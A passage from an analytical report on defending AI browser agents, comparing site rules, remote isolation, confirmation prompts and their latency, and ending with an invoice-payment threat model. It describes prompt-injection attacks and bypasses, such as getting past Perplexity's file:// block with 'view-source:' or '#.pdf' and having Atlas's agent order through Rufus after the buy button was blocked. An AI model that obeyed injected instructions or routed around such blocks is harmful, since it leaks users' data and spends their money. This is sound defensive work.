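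With one click, a hostile site could add false entries to the browsing history. The agent later treated these entries as facts about the user, and they stayed until the user cleared the history. A disposable browser avoids this, but a service that saves browsing history between sessions might save the false entries too.

### What the companies fixed

Google patched everything Zenity reported. Perplexity blocked addresses that begin with "file://", which open files on the computer. The researchers got past the block by putting "view-source:" in front of the address. They later found that adding "#.pdf" or "#.html" to the end also worked. They reported both methods to Perplexity, and SC Media wrote in August that the company had fixed the flaw. These bypasses are a good reason to remove the browser's access to the disk instead of listing forbidden addresses.

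Anthropic received the Claude findings in December 2025 and January 2026 and classified them as "informative". OpenAI acknowledged the Atlas report in January. SecurityWeek found that neither set of issues had been patched when Zenity published them. CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* reports that some of the five companies described the behaviour as intended.

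Zenity sells security for AI agents and announced $125 million in new funding that week. Its summary gives no success rates. The attack on Claude may now fail at its first step, because Claude Opus 5 resists prompt injections much better than earlier models.

### When the agent asks first

When a rule can't safely allow or forbid a step in advance, the usual last defence is to ask the user to confirm it. Parker lists three cases when Chrome's agent does this.

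| Trigger | How Chrome recognises it |
|---|---|
| Opening a sensitive site, such as one for banking or medical information | A fixed list of sites |
| Signing in with Google Password Manager | The browser performs the sign-in itself |
| Buying, paying, sending a message or taking another consequential step | Partly through models, so the agent "will try to pause" |

The list of sensitive sites is reliable for the sites on it. If a forum post sends the agent to the user's bank, Chrome asks the user before opening the bank's page, and a user who wanted only a summary has a good chance of noticing that something is wrong. Guardio's fake shop would not be on any such list, so protection would depend on Chrome recognising the purchase. For some steps, the agent asks the user to finish the task. It also keeps a log of its work, and the user can interrupt it at any time.

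Participants in *PrivWeb* (2025), a study of privacy protection for web agents, called for alerts and an extra confirmation in sensitive situations. But *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) reviews research on older dialogs and reports that few people read or understood the permission screens shown when they installed an app. People also tended to accept consent notices that looked like familiar boilerplate. Repetition makes this worse, according to the studies reviewed in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026).

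Agents can produce a great many approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents working with files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. These agents ran commands on a computer, so the proportions may not hold for browsing, but a prompt showing only "click element 39" is no easier to judge than one showing an obscure command.

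Even attentive users may not notice that an agent has been compromised. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks, such as choosing the best candidate from a set of CVs, to do with an AI agent that had been secretly compromised. Only 8.6% noticed an attack and 2.7% identified it correctly, although three-quarters had felt confident that they could recognise AI risks. Technical experts often did worse because they paid more attention to how the agent worked than to what it produced.

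The experiment mostly measured whether people spot a bad result, which is harder than answering a direct question about a payment. Its findings on warnings are more relevant here. Warnings worked best when they interrupted the task and the user could check the claim with little effort. Some other security warnings increased people's trust in the agent, presumably because a system that issues warnings seems careful.

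Supervision can help with some kinds of manipulation. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people used pages designed to push visitors into poor choices, both completing tasks alone and supervising recordings of an agent doing them. They could pause the recording to simulate a confirmation request, then let it continue to approve or skip ahead to object. According to the summary in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, supervisors avoided more of the manipulation, but their attention narrowed and the work took more mental effort. Letting a video play is also easier than approving an action in most real dialogs.

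One response is to ask users for permission less often. The UW Security and Privacy Research Lab's *Security, Privacy, and Safety for Agentic AI Systems* describes a model that predicts which data permissions a user would grant, based on a study of how people decide. Such a model could remove many routine prompts. But a wrong prediction could grant access the user would have refused, and an attacker would look for requests that resemble the ones users usually approve.

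When an agent needs the user's approval, the request should be easy to check. If the agent is buying a shed, "Allow the agent to continue?" is nearly useless. A request that shows the shop's address, the total and the delivery address lets the user compare all three with what they wanted. The browser should show the request outside the page, where the seller can't alter it. It should submit the order only if it still matches what the user approved, because the page could change after approval, just as it can between a screen capture and the agent's click.

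Some harmful actions look harmless even in a well-designed confirmation request. OpenAI had stopped Atlas's agent from pressing Amazon's final purchase button, so Zenity injected instructions that made the agent ask Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to place the order. A confirmation request before that step would have shown the user a chat message, leaving them to realise that sending it would buy something.

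## How much delay each control adds

Controls add delay because software has to check a click before the browser carries it out, and a remote browser has to receive each command over a network. Unlike a person, an agent doesn't notice lag after every scroll and keystroke, but any delay in the browser adds to the several seconds it usually waits for its model at each step.

### What a person notices

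Cloete and Holliman (2019), in *Measuring and simulating latency in interactive remote rendering systems*, studied set-ups in which a server draws 3D graphics and streams the pictures to the user's device. Pixel pushing works in much the same way. They divide the delay between an input and its visible result into seven parts:

delay = input device + user's computer (sending) + network (out) + server + network (back) + user's computer (receiving) + monitor

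Earlier research suggests how much delay people tolerate. Below 70 milliseconds, people feel that their action caused the result. Above 160 milliseconds, the action and the result start to seem unconnected. Above 500 milliseconds, people exploring a dataset do less and notice less.

The network usually adds the most delay, and Cloete and Holliman found that real long-distance connections had delays of more than 70 milliseconds. The server can also add a lot. On the same 2017 laptop, capturing and compressing a picture took about 18 milliseconds with one game engine and 95 with another, so slow encoding alone can use up the whole allowance. An isolation service for human users therefore needs fast encoding and servers close to them.

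Independent measurements of the delay added by commercial isolation services are hard to find, and sellers' assurances that users will barely notice a difference are no substitute. Because the delay depends so much on distance, a company considering a service would do best to time it from its own offices.

An agent's harness often waits for the reply to each command before sending the next, so the delays add up. An extra 80 milliseconds on each of 100 commands sent this way adds 8 seconds. A person can keep typing while earlier keystrokes are still on their way to the server, so the same delay on 100 keystrokes is irritating but doesn't make the typing take 8 seconds longer.

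### A task of 20 steps

A simple formula gives the length of an agent's task:

task time = steps × (model time + rule check + messages × round trip + rendering)

Model time is how long the model takes to choose an action. "Messages" is the number of messages in each step that can't be sent until the previous one has been answered. A round trip is the time between sending a message to the browser's machine and receiving the reply. Rendering is the time the browser takes to update the page and capture it.

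Suppose an agent takes 20 steps to order a shed, and its model needs 8 seconds per step, or 160 seconds in total. The comparison leaves out rendering because it would take about as long with the same browser running locally or remotely.

A rule check that takes 0.05 seconds on the user's machine, run once per step, adds 1 second to a 20-step task. A browser on a distant server may add much more. If the round trip takes 80 milliseconds and the harness exchanges 40 messages one after another in each step, the network adds 3.2 seconds per step, or 64 seconds in total. If the harness sends all the instructions for a step in one message, the network adds 1.6 seconds in total.

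Forty messages is a plausible number for one step. Software that clicks a button through the DevTools Protocol may send separate commands to look up the element, scroll to it, find its position, press and release the mouse, and request a new capture. Cloudflare mentions dozens of messages for a single screenshot.

| Set-up | 8-second model steps | 1-second model steps |
|---|---|---|
| Local browser, no rule check | 160 s | 20 s |
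| Local browser, 0.05-second check | 161 s (+0.6%) | 21 s (+5%) |
| Remote browser, 40 messages per step | 224 s (+40%) | 84 s (+320%) |
| Remote browser, one batched message per step | 161.6 s (+1%) | 21.6 s (+8%) |
| Remote browser, 40 messages, harness beside it | 160.8 s (+0.5%) | 20.8 s (+4%) |

The added seconds are the same in both columns, but they take up a much larger share of the agent's time when the model is fast. With 1-second steps, the agent with the distant browser spends more than three-quarters of its time waiting for the network. Models already vary widely in speed. Jiang and colleagues put a typical reasoning step at 5 to 15 seconds, while the small model that Iqbal tested planned a whole page in a median of 2.5 seconds.

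The last row assumes that the harness runs in the same data centre as the browser, with a round trip of 1 millisecond, so exchanging 40 messages takes 0.04 seconds. The harness still has to call the model once per step, as it would from the user's laptop. The user's connection carries only the request, the result and any questions during the task.

An agent on a laptop can also work through an isolation service designed for people. The agent reads the local copy of the page without using the network, and each click takes about one round trip before the updated copy starts to arrive. The delay should therefore be closer to the batched case than to the 40-message case, plus the time the service takes to encode the page.

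### Rules that ordinary code checks

CELLMATE is an extension that checks each web request against a policy, using a file called the sitemap to determine what the request means. Meng and colleagues timed it on 11 automated page visits on GitLab, from the first request until the last page finished loading, and averaged 30 trials.

| Entries in the sitemap | Total time | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| CELLMATE off | 13.93 s | |
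| 100 | 14.94 s | 7.25% |
| 200 | 15.35 s | 10.10% |
| 300 | 16.02 s | 15% |

GitLab documents about 190 functions that outside programs can use, so the middle row is probably the most realistic for GitLab. The extension also used about 25 MB of memory, regardless of the sitemap's size.

This test ran without a model, which makes the percentages look high. CELLMATE added between 0.09 and 0.19 seconds per visit. That would have been 1% to 2% of the total time if a model had spent 8 seconds choosing each visit, and 4% to 8% if it had spent 1 second. Meng and colleagues say the model's delay "effectively" masks the overhead. This is slightly overstated, because CELLMATE checks requests after the model has chosen an action, so its delay adds to the model's.

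The test also leaves out the preparation before a task. CELLMATE calls a model once to identify the sites and then once per site to choose the policies. If each call took 8 seconds, a task on one site would start 16 seconds late, not counting the time the user spends reading the permissions. The calls might be faster because they involve no screenshots, but choosing the policies could easily take longer than enforcing them.

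Checking for page changes between capture and click adds even less delay. Jiang and colleagues measured less than 0.05 seconds per cycle on all 14 of their test sites. The delay is short because most of the work happens while the model is running.

A false alarm adds far more delay than the check itself. After cancelling a click, the agent may need another 8-second step to look at the page and decide again. That step takes as long as 160 checks. On a page that changes constantly, the agent might keep cancelling clicks and never finish.

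Jiang and colleagues also suggest having a model compare the result of each action with what the agent intended. This could catch mistakes the earlier check misses, but it requires another capture and model call. If the call took as long as choosing the action, it would double the model time in the 20-step task to 320 seconds. Chrome's User Alignment Critic also uses a model to review each action, although a small model with little to read could respond much faster.

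### Controls that call the model again

SOPGuard gets its origin labels by prompting the agent's own model. Wang and colleagues timed complete tasks, including all the model's work, on four sets of tests with three models, and ran everything five times. SOPGuard added 2.07% to 5.79% to task time, or about 1 to 5 seconds.

The smallest percentage increase in average time was 2.1%, for GPT-5.4 on Mind2Web, a set of general browsing tasks (from 132.38 to 135.12 seconds). The largest was 5.8%, for OpenAI's o3 on the researchers' own SOPBench tasks (from 54.88 to 58.06 seconds). The differences were small but statistically significant in every case.

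This is a surprisingly short delay for a control that prompts the model again after its responses. The extra answers are probably short, since many responses contain no new data to label.

A faster model should also do the labelling faster, so the percentage delay SOPGuard adds may stay about the same as models improve. The SOPBench results fit this, since SOPGuard slowed GPT-5.4-mini by 5.3% and o3 by 5.8%, although GPT-5.4-mini finished the tasks in about 33 seconds and o3 took 55. A faster model does not shorten a network round trip, however.

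INTACT shows the model one page element at a time and is by far the slowest of these controls. Iqbal also timed it against the whole-page planner from the attack test. The figures are median planning times across 1,091 harmless tasks.

| | Whole-page planner | INTACT |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 1 | 55 |
| Time | 2.5 s | 83.2 s |
| Cost | $0.0021 | $0.0045 |

The number of calls per page ranged from 8 to 321. Iqbal also excluded seven pages on which INTACT's planning took more than 15 minutes, so the slowest cases are missing. The cost rose much less than the time because the model's provider charges less for instructions repeated from one call to the next.

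INTACT checks the page's chunks four at a time but goes through the elements in the chosen chunk one by one, because each decision depends on the log of earlier actions. Each element adds about 2.6 seconds and each chunk about 0.6 seconds, so going through the elements takes roughly three-quarters of the time.

Most of this waiting may be avoidable. About 88% of the elements need no action, and deciding to leave an element alone doesn't change the log. So Iqbal proposes deciding on all the elements in the chunk at once. If the model chooses an action for one, INTACT would add that action to the log and decide again on the elements after it. Each decision would still use the same information as it does now.

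Iqbal estimates from the recorded decisions that this would cut the median from 83.2 to 12.5 seconds. The longest chain of sequential calls would shrink from 34 to five. INTACT would make about 26 extra calls, costing roughly $0.0014 per task. But Iqbal has not built this version, and the estimate assumes that the model would make the same decisions again and that many simultaneous calls would be as fast as single ones. The second assumption could fail if the provider limits how many calls a customer can make at once.

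These times cover planning on a single page. At the median speed, planning a task across five pages would take about seven minutes with INTACT now, a little over one minute with parallel calls, and 12.5 seconds with the whole-page planner. The gap would be smaller for an agent that calls its model before every click instead of planning several actions at once. Iqbal also cites research in which agents needed tens of minutes for computer tasks that people finish in a few minutes.

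Slow planning also gives the page 83 seconds to change before the agent acts. That is a good reason for INTACT users to add a check for page changes, but harmless changes would also be more likely to trigger it during such a long wait.

### Why Cloudflare separated its agent browsers

Browser Run was slower while it shared machines with Cloudflare's isolation service for human users. In May 2026, Cloudflare explained that the isolation service used larger container images, the software packages from which a server starts each browser, so browsers took longer to start. The shared browsers were also poorly spread around the world, which lengthened round trips.

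Cloudflare's move to separate containers added a delay at first. A small coordinating program started close to the customer, but the browser it controlled could start on the other side of the world. The distance hardly mattered for a single command, but it slowed a screenshot that needed dozens of messages. Cloudflare now keeps groups of browsers ready in each region and pairs each browser with a nearby coordinator. If a region's records of free browsers fall behind, Cloudflare uses a backup region until they catch up, so some customers may temporarily get a more distant browser.

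Cloudflare also changed how it handles quick actions, which are single jobs such as taking a screenshot or extracting a page's text. For a screenshot, its software used to send separate commands to open a page, go to the address, wait for it to load and take the picture. It now sends one request with all the details, and the container carries out the whole sequence. This saves time in the same way as the batched message in the 20-step task.

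After the move, response times for quick actions fell by more than 50%. Cloudflare doesn't say how much of the drop came from batching, shorter distances or having browsers ready. It also gives no times in seconds, so the figure can't be used directly in the formula.

An agent in the middle of a task may gain less from batching. The harness can batch the parts of one step, such as clicking, waiting and capturing the page, but it can't include the next click in that batch if the model has to see the new page before choosing where to click.

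Customers can also wait less for a browser because Cloudflare quadrupled its limits in May, to 60 new browsers a minute and 120 at once. A company running 200 agents at once would still have 80 of them waiting, and faster rule checks would not shorten that wait.

### Kitesurf against Chromium

Martinho and colleagues compared Kitesurf with copies of Chromium that were already running. They used quick actions on 14 web addresses and reported the medians of five runs.

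| Measure | Kitesurf | Chromium |
|---|---|---|
| Processor time, screenshot | 380 ms | 1,173 ms |
| Processor time, HTML extraction | 229 ms | 877 ms |
| Memory, screenshot | 57.8 MiB | 271.0 MiB |
| Memory, HTML extraction | 39.4 MiB | 273.7 MiB |
| Elapsed time, screenshot | 1,148 ms | 637 ms |
| Elapsed time, HTML extraction | 820 ms | 472 ms |

Kitesurf took 1.8 times as long as Chromium to take screenshots but used about a third of the processor time. Chromium's processor time exceeded its elapsed time, so it must have been using several processor cores at once. Kitesurf used the processor for about a third of its elapsed time, so it must have spent much of the rest waiting, perhaps for pages to arrive or for its separate components to respond.

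Martinho and colleagues attribute most of the gap to drawing the page and encoding the image. This can't be the whole explanation, because Kitesurf was also 1.7 times slower at extracting HTML, which shouldn't require an image. They add that Chromium had an advantage because it was already running and had prepared the code for pages it had seen before.

An earlier set of results suggests that Kitesurf had a long fixed delay. Cloudflare's *kitesurf · bench* (2026) lists times from 13 May, soon after work on the browser began. Kitesurf took 1,437 milliseconds to capture Example Domain, a nearly empty page, while Chromium took 587. To capture The Cloudflare Blog, Kitesurf took 3,755 milliseconds and Chromium took 1,132. Extracting the HTML of Hacker News took almost the same time in both browsers, 1,486 milliseconds in Kitesurf and 1,472 in Chromium.

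In the May test of ten pages, Kitesurf's median screenshot took 2.8 times as long as Chromium's. The ratio fell to 1.8 in August, which suggests real progress, but that test used different pages, which may explain some of the improvement.

The May test also left out network delay between machines, because a single Cloudflare program called both browsers. Someone using either browser from a laptop would have to add the time for their own network round trips. The results come from Kitesurf's maker, but they are now easier to check because the browser is open source and people can run it on their own computers (Cloudflare, *Kitesurf is now open source*).

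The August screenshot times can be used for the rendering part of the formula. If each of the 20 steps needed one screenshot and the model took 8 seconds per step, the task would take 173 seconds with Chromium and 183 with Kitesurf, a 6% increase. If the model took 1 second per step, the times would be 33 and 43 seconds, a 31% increase. These estimates probably overstate the difference, because a quick action includes loading the page, and an agent often takes several steps on a page it has already loaded.

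For a company running thousands of agents, the savings in memory and processor time may be worth a few extra seconds per task, but a person waiting for one answer would probably prefer Chromium.

### Why the figures don't form a ranking

The percentages look comparable, but they measure different things.

| Control | What the test timed | Was the model's time included? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
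| CELLMATE | 11 page visits on one site | No | 7.25–15% slower |
| SOPGuard | Complete tasks | Yes | 2.07–5.79% slower |
| Check for page changes | One cycle of planning and clicking | No | Less than 0.05 s added |
| INTACT | Planning on one page | Yes | 83.2 s instead of 2.5 s |
| Kitesurf | One quick action | No | 1.7–1.8 times as long as Chromium |
| Browser Run's new containers | Quick actions before and after the move | No | More than 50% faster |

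CELLMATE probably adds less delay to a typical task than SOPGuard, even though its percentage is higher. The percentage is higher because CELLMATE's 1 to 2 seconds were measured against 14 seconds of page loading, while SOPGuard's 1 to 5 seconds were measured against tasks that took up to three and a half minutes.

The tests also differ in their models, websites and equipment. Running all the controls on the same tasks, with the same model and connection, would allow a fair comparison of speed. It wouldn't show which control is best, because they stop different attacks. For example, a check for page changes takes almost no time, but it can't stop an agent from sending private data to the wrong site.

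### Waiting for approval and starting again

These timings exclude the time a person takes to approve an action. If a user takes 15 seconds to read and answer a request, one approval adds as much time as 300 checks of 0.05 seconds. Four approvals add a minute, almost as much as the 40 messages per step add in the worked example. If the user has left the agent to work alone and comes back after ten minutes, the other delays are small by comparison.

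It is therefore worth using some computing time to avoid needless requests. The cruder labelling that Wang and colleagues rejected for SOPGuard would have saved a few seconds of model time, but a single unnecessary pop-up would usually have taken the user longer than that to handle.

In Iqbal's tests, the 112 harmless tasks that INTACT would have interrupted contained about 350 actions on outside companies' elements. If each action triggered a separate request, the user would have to answer about three per task, which would take about 45 seconds at 15 seconds each. Grouping the requests for one page could save time, though the user might look at each action less carefully.

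The delay also depends on when the user is asked for approval. CELLMATE prompts the user to approve permissions at the start, when the user has just typed the task and is probably still there. SOPGuard prompts the user when the agent is about to move data, which may be long after the user has turned to something else. Asking early reduces waiting, but the user has to approve general permissions without seeing the exact text the agent will later send.

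A blocked task can add more delay than any approval. Suppose CELLMATE's model leaves out the permission to place an order, and the agent is blocked at the 15th of 20 steps, after 120 seconds. The agent loses little time if it can resume once the user adds the permission, but if it has to start again, the order takes at least 280 seconds in total.

The user may also have to finish a disrupted task by hand. If this took five minutes for each of the 3.7% of tasks that INTACT disrupted, it would add an average of about 11 seconds across all tasks. That is slightly more than the 10 seconds of planning that INTACT would add per page with parallel calls.

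Logging in to a new remote browser also adds a delay that is easy to overlook. If the login takes the user 45 seconds, it adds far more time than the 1.6 seconds of network delay from batched messages.

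## Using both controls on one task

Suppose an employee asks an agent to pay a supplier's invoice. The agent opens the invoice, a PDF attached to an email, and finds the amount and the supplier's bank account number. It logs in to the company's accounting site, types both into a payment form, presses "Pay" and downloads the receipt.

### Five attacks on an invoice

The agent could use the employee's own browser, which is logged in to everything the employee works with, or a new remote browser logged in only to the email and accounting sites.

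Either browser can run with or without rules. Here the rules let the agent open only the accounting and email sites. On the accounting site it may submit a payment but not edit supplier records, and on the email site it may read messages but not send them. It may download only PDF files from the accounting site. The harness cancels a click if the page has changed since the last capture.

The table assumes that the model follows any injected instruction, that the agent clicks by screen position and that nobody is watching.

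| Attack | Local browser | Local browser with rules | Remote browser | Remote browser with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The PDF exploits a flaw in the browser | Attacker can take over the laptop | Attacker can take over the laptop | Attacker can take over the remote browser and both logins | Attacker can take over the remote browser and both logins |
| Hidden text tells the agent to send private data to another site | Data leaks from any logged-in account | Blocked | Data leaks from the two accounts | Blocked |
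| The invoice shows the attacker's account number | Attacker gets the money | Attacker gets the money | Attacker gets the money | Attacker gets the money |
| A page offers a harmful program as the receipt | Program reaches the laptop | Blocked | Program stays on the server | Blocked |
| Another button moves under the agent's click | Agent presses the wrong button | Click cancelled | Agent presses the wrong button | Click cancelled |

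The rules don't stop the exploit because the PDF arrives through a permitted site and attacks the browser directly, without needing the agent to do anything forbidden. Remote isolation protects the laptop, but the attacker may make a payment through the open accounting session. Rules that run inside a browser the attacker controls are no longer reliable. A site list enforced outside the browser could still stop stolen data from going to unlisted addresses, but it would let the payment through.

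The agent could use two disposable browsers, with only the second logged in to the accounting site. It would read the PDF invoice in the first and pass only the amount and account number to the second. An exploit in the PDF could then falsify those two values but could not use the accounting login.

The site list stops the hidden instruction in the table because that instruction names a site outside the list. The attacker could instead tell the agent to email the data, which involves only a permitted site, so the task also needs the ban on sending email.

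In this example, the rules stop three of the five attacks. The remote browser stops none completely, but it limits the damage from three. The main reason to add isolation to good rules is to limit the damage from the exploit and from any harmful PDF that gets past the download rule.

### The changed account number

An attacker who has broken into the supplier's mailbox can send a genuine-looking invoice with only the account number changed. The agent then does exactly what the employee asked. Both sites are on the list, the amount is right, and the payment request looks like any other. Isolation doesn't stop the attack because there is no hostile code. Even a model that resisted every prompt injection could make the payment, because the invoice contains no injected instructions.

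SOPGuard, which tracks where data came from, would pause when the agent copied the number from the email site to the accounting site. But it would do the same for a genuine invoice, and its pop-up shows the two origins but not whether the number is correct.

Menlo Security promotes its product with a slightly different invoice attack. In Help Net Security's *Menlo Security delivers unified governance and threat prevention for AI agents*, the invoice contains a white-on-white instruction for the agent to send the payment to another account, while the human supervisor sees a normal invoice. This is an illustration, not a test result. Removing hidden text would stop the attack, and a person who compared the payment form with the invoice would see that the account numbers differ. Neither defence works if the attacker changes the visible account number, because the form and the invoice then match.

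One remedy is a rule that restricts the value itself. CELLMATE can cap the total of an order, and a similar rule could allow a payment only to a particular account. The permitted account number must not come from the invoice, because if the employee copies it from there into the task, the rule will approve the attacker's account. A cap on the amount would limit the loss but not prevent it.

Checking against trusted records is more practical for regular suppliers. The company stores each supplier's account number in the accounting system, and the agent selects the supplier by name instead of typing a number. The number on the invoice then has no effect on where the money goes. An attacker would next try to get the stored number changed, so the agent should not have permission to edit supplier records.

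New suppliers have no record to check, and existing ones sometimes change banks. In those cases, someone at the company should phone the supplier on a number the company already had, because the attacker may also have changed the phone number on the invoice.

A person can also catch the change during confirmation if the request makes it visible. If the request is only "Pay 4,200 dollars to account 5518?", the employee can check the account number only against the invoice, which has the same number. A request that also shows the account used for the supplier's last payment is much easier to judge. This fits the finding by Li and colleagues that warnings worked best when people could check them with little effort. If the request appears only when the number has changed, employees will see it rarely and may be more likely to read it.

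### Managed-browser policies in a hosted browser

Companies use Chrome's enterprise policies to manage employees' browsers. In March 2026, AWS announced that customers could also apply these policies to the browsers it hosts for AI agents (*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore adds support for Chrome policies and custom root*, 2026).

HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Control where your AI agents can browse with Chrome enterprise policies* (2026), a repost of an AWS tutorial, notes that an agent processing invoices on one portal doesn't need search engines or social media. The customer blocks every address and then lists the exceptions. In the tutorial's test, the browser opened AWS's documentation and blocked Wikipedia. Chrome applies the list regardless of the model's output, so an injected instruction can't make the browser open a blocked site.

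AWS's managed policies apply to every session of a particular browser, and settings for an individual session can't override them. Its recommended policies work more like user preferences. A security team can therefore use managed policies to set the limits while developers work on the agent.

The tutorial also turns off the password manager, autofill and all downloads. The invoice task would need a different download setting because this one would block the receipt.

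Developer tools have to stay on, though an administrator might well turn them off for employees, because AgentCore's automation uses the DevTools Protocol. If they are disabled, the harness still connects, but Chrome rejects its commands and they time out.

The tutorial wrongly says that a plain host name in the site list matches only that host and that a leading dot adds its subdomains. In Chrome, a plain host name also matches its subdomains, and a leading dot excludes them. An administrator who followed the tutorial could therefore permit more addresses than intended, including made-up subdomains of approved sites, which Trail of Bits used to leak data.

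A browser extension could enforce rules about particular actions on a site. AgentCore has been able to load extensions since January, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser now supports custom browser extensions* (2026). AWS promotes the feature for custom logins and automated testing. CELLMATE is a Chrome extension, so a customer could in principle run it or something similar in AgentCore, but would have to test the combination.

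### Menlo's single policy engine

Menlo Security's *The Security Platform for the Modern Enterprise Browser* advertises one policy engine that applies a company's rules to people and agents through a browser extension, Menlo's cloud browser or its agent runtime, MARS. The rules can differ between the two groups. In August, Menlo extended MARS to assistants such as Copilot in Edge, Gemini in Chrome and Claude Code (Menlo Security, 2026).

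For the invoice task, Menlo Security could limit the agent to the two sites and save the receipt only to approved storage. It could also take the accounting password from the company's password vault and enter it only at the verified address, without showing it to the agent. However, a misled agent could still misuse the account.

MARS can also apply rules for a specific task. In Menlo's example, the service stops an agent's click on a "Delete" button before it reaches the site. Other examples are rules against connecting to an unauthorised server and exceeding a session's character limit. None of these rules compares an account number with the company's records, so the changed invoice would probably get through unless the customer added such a check elsewhere.

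With a single engine, the security team doesn't have to write the same rule three times. It also reduces the chance that an employee is forbidden to upload a customer list while the employee's agent is allowed to. But a mistake in a shared rule can affect every browser at once.

### Setup and access to page data

Listing the permitted sites takes some work because the accounting site may use a separate host for logging in and another for storing receipts. The agent will fail if either is missing from the list, and an administrator will probably need several trial runs to find every host the agent needs.

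Updating the policies later also takes work. AWS's *Using browser enterprise policies* explains that the service reads the policy files when the customer creates a browser or starts a session, and ignores later edits. If the accounting site moved its login page, the customer would apparently have to create a new browser with the updated list. The customer also has to supply recommended policies again for every session.

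Some companies issue their own security certificates for internal sites. If the accounting site uses one, the customer also has to give the hosted browser the company's root certificate, or the browser won't connect. The same applies if the company's network decrypts web traffic to inspect it.

A remote browser gives its provider technical access to private pages, because it decrypts the invoice and the accounting pages on another company's server. Anything the agent types also passes through that server. Rules in a local browser can check a payment on the employee's laptop instead, although the model's provider still receives whatever the agent reads.

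A session recording may keep this information for longer. AgentCore's optional recordings can include page content, clicks and form interactions, according to AWS's *Session Recording and Replay*. Cloudflare leaves recording off by default and deletes recordings after 30 days.

Menlo's recordings can include typed text and a full copy of the network traffic. MARS can also store cookies and session tokens so that an agent doesn't have to log in again, and it can inspect messages between the agent and an outside model. Menlo needs some of this access because it can't mask a card number or stop a leak without reading the data. But a customer who uses all these functions is trusting Menlo with nearly everything the agent sees and does.

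### Gartner's advice to block AI browsers

In December 2025, Gartner gave companies much simpler advice in a report titled *Cybersecurity Must Block AI Browsers for Now*. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use*, Gartner listed risks including prompt injection, stolen logins and expensive mistakes in company purchases. It also worried that employees would have their browsers complete mandatory security training for them.

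Gartner's definition of an AI browser covers any browser with an AI sidebar and the ability to act for the user. Thurrott's *Gartner* points out that Microsoft Edge, which comes with Windows, meets this definition. A company that followed the advice literally would have to block Edge, or at least turn off its AI functions.

In Computer Weekly's *Why organisations must block AI browsers*, the Gartner analyst Dennis Xu sets out conditions for later trials. He says a company should first review the security of the cloud service behind the browser. If the service passes, employees who understand AI well can try the browser on low-risk tasks and watch what it does. Xu also advises turning off data retention and regularly deleting stored histories and memories. These trials would exclude the invoice task, because Xu rules out sensitive data and critical applications.

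Gartner does not appear to have revised this advice, which SC Media was still citing in August. A Gartner market guide from February is more favourable to a different kind of product, the secure enterprise browser. According to Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Gartner Market Guide for Secure Enterprise Browsers* (2026), Gartner expects 25% of organisations to add at least one to their remote access tools by 2028, up from about 10%. Palo Alto sells one of these browsers, and the forecast covers adoption, not whether agents are safe in them.

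Gartner's blanket advice was reasonable at the time, since University of Washington researchers stole data through Atlas weeks later. That advice is less suited to a restricted remote browser with no logins.

### Why OpenAI retired Atlas

OpenAI announced the end of Atlas less than nine months after launching it. According to *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (OpenAI, 2026), the company was applying what it had learned from Atlas to its replacements, the ChatGPT desktop app and Chrome extension. The new browser experience will support multiple tabs, downloads and account logins, according to *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* (OpenAI).

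Neither page gives security as a reason for retiring Atlas. The help page does tell people to switch because a discontinued browser may stop receiving security updates, but that risk is a result of the retirement.

Explanations from outside OpenAI mostly concern business. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) links the closure to a wider effort to combine products and cut "side quests". Engadget's *OpenAI's browser isn't dead, it just moved to the ChatGPT app* (2026) doubts that OpenAI saw Atlas as a distraction and argues that the company decided a browser works better as a feature of ChatGPT. PPC Land (2026) suggests that low usage played a part, citing HUMAN Security figures in which Atlas had 20.3% of agent traffic in May and Comet had about 47%. The retirement is not an admission that agentic browsers can't be made safe.

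According to an OpenAI statement quoted by Willison (2026), the company's replacement agent, ChatGPT Work, runs in the cloud on the web and on phones, while the desktop version can also use local files and programs with the user's permission. Administrators can control the cloud version's browser use and network access and restrict sensitive actions in connected systems. This setup resembles the remote browser with rules in the invoice example.

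The desktop app is closer to the local set-ups. Its built-in browser can log in to accounts and download files, whereas OpenAI had not let Atlas's agent download anything. A company that moved from Atlas to the desktop app without setting new limits may therefore have given its agents more access.
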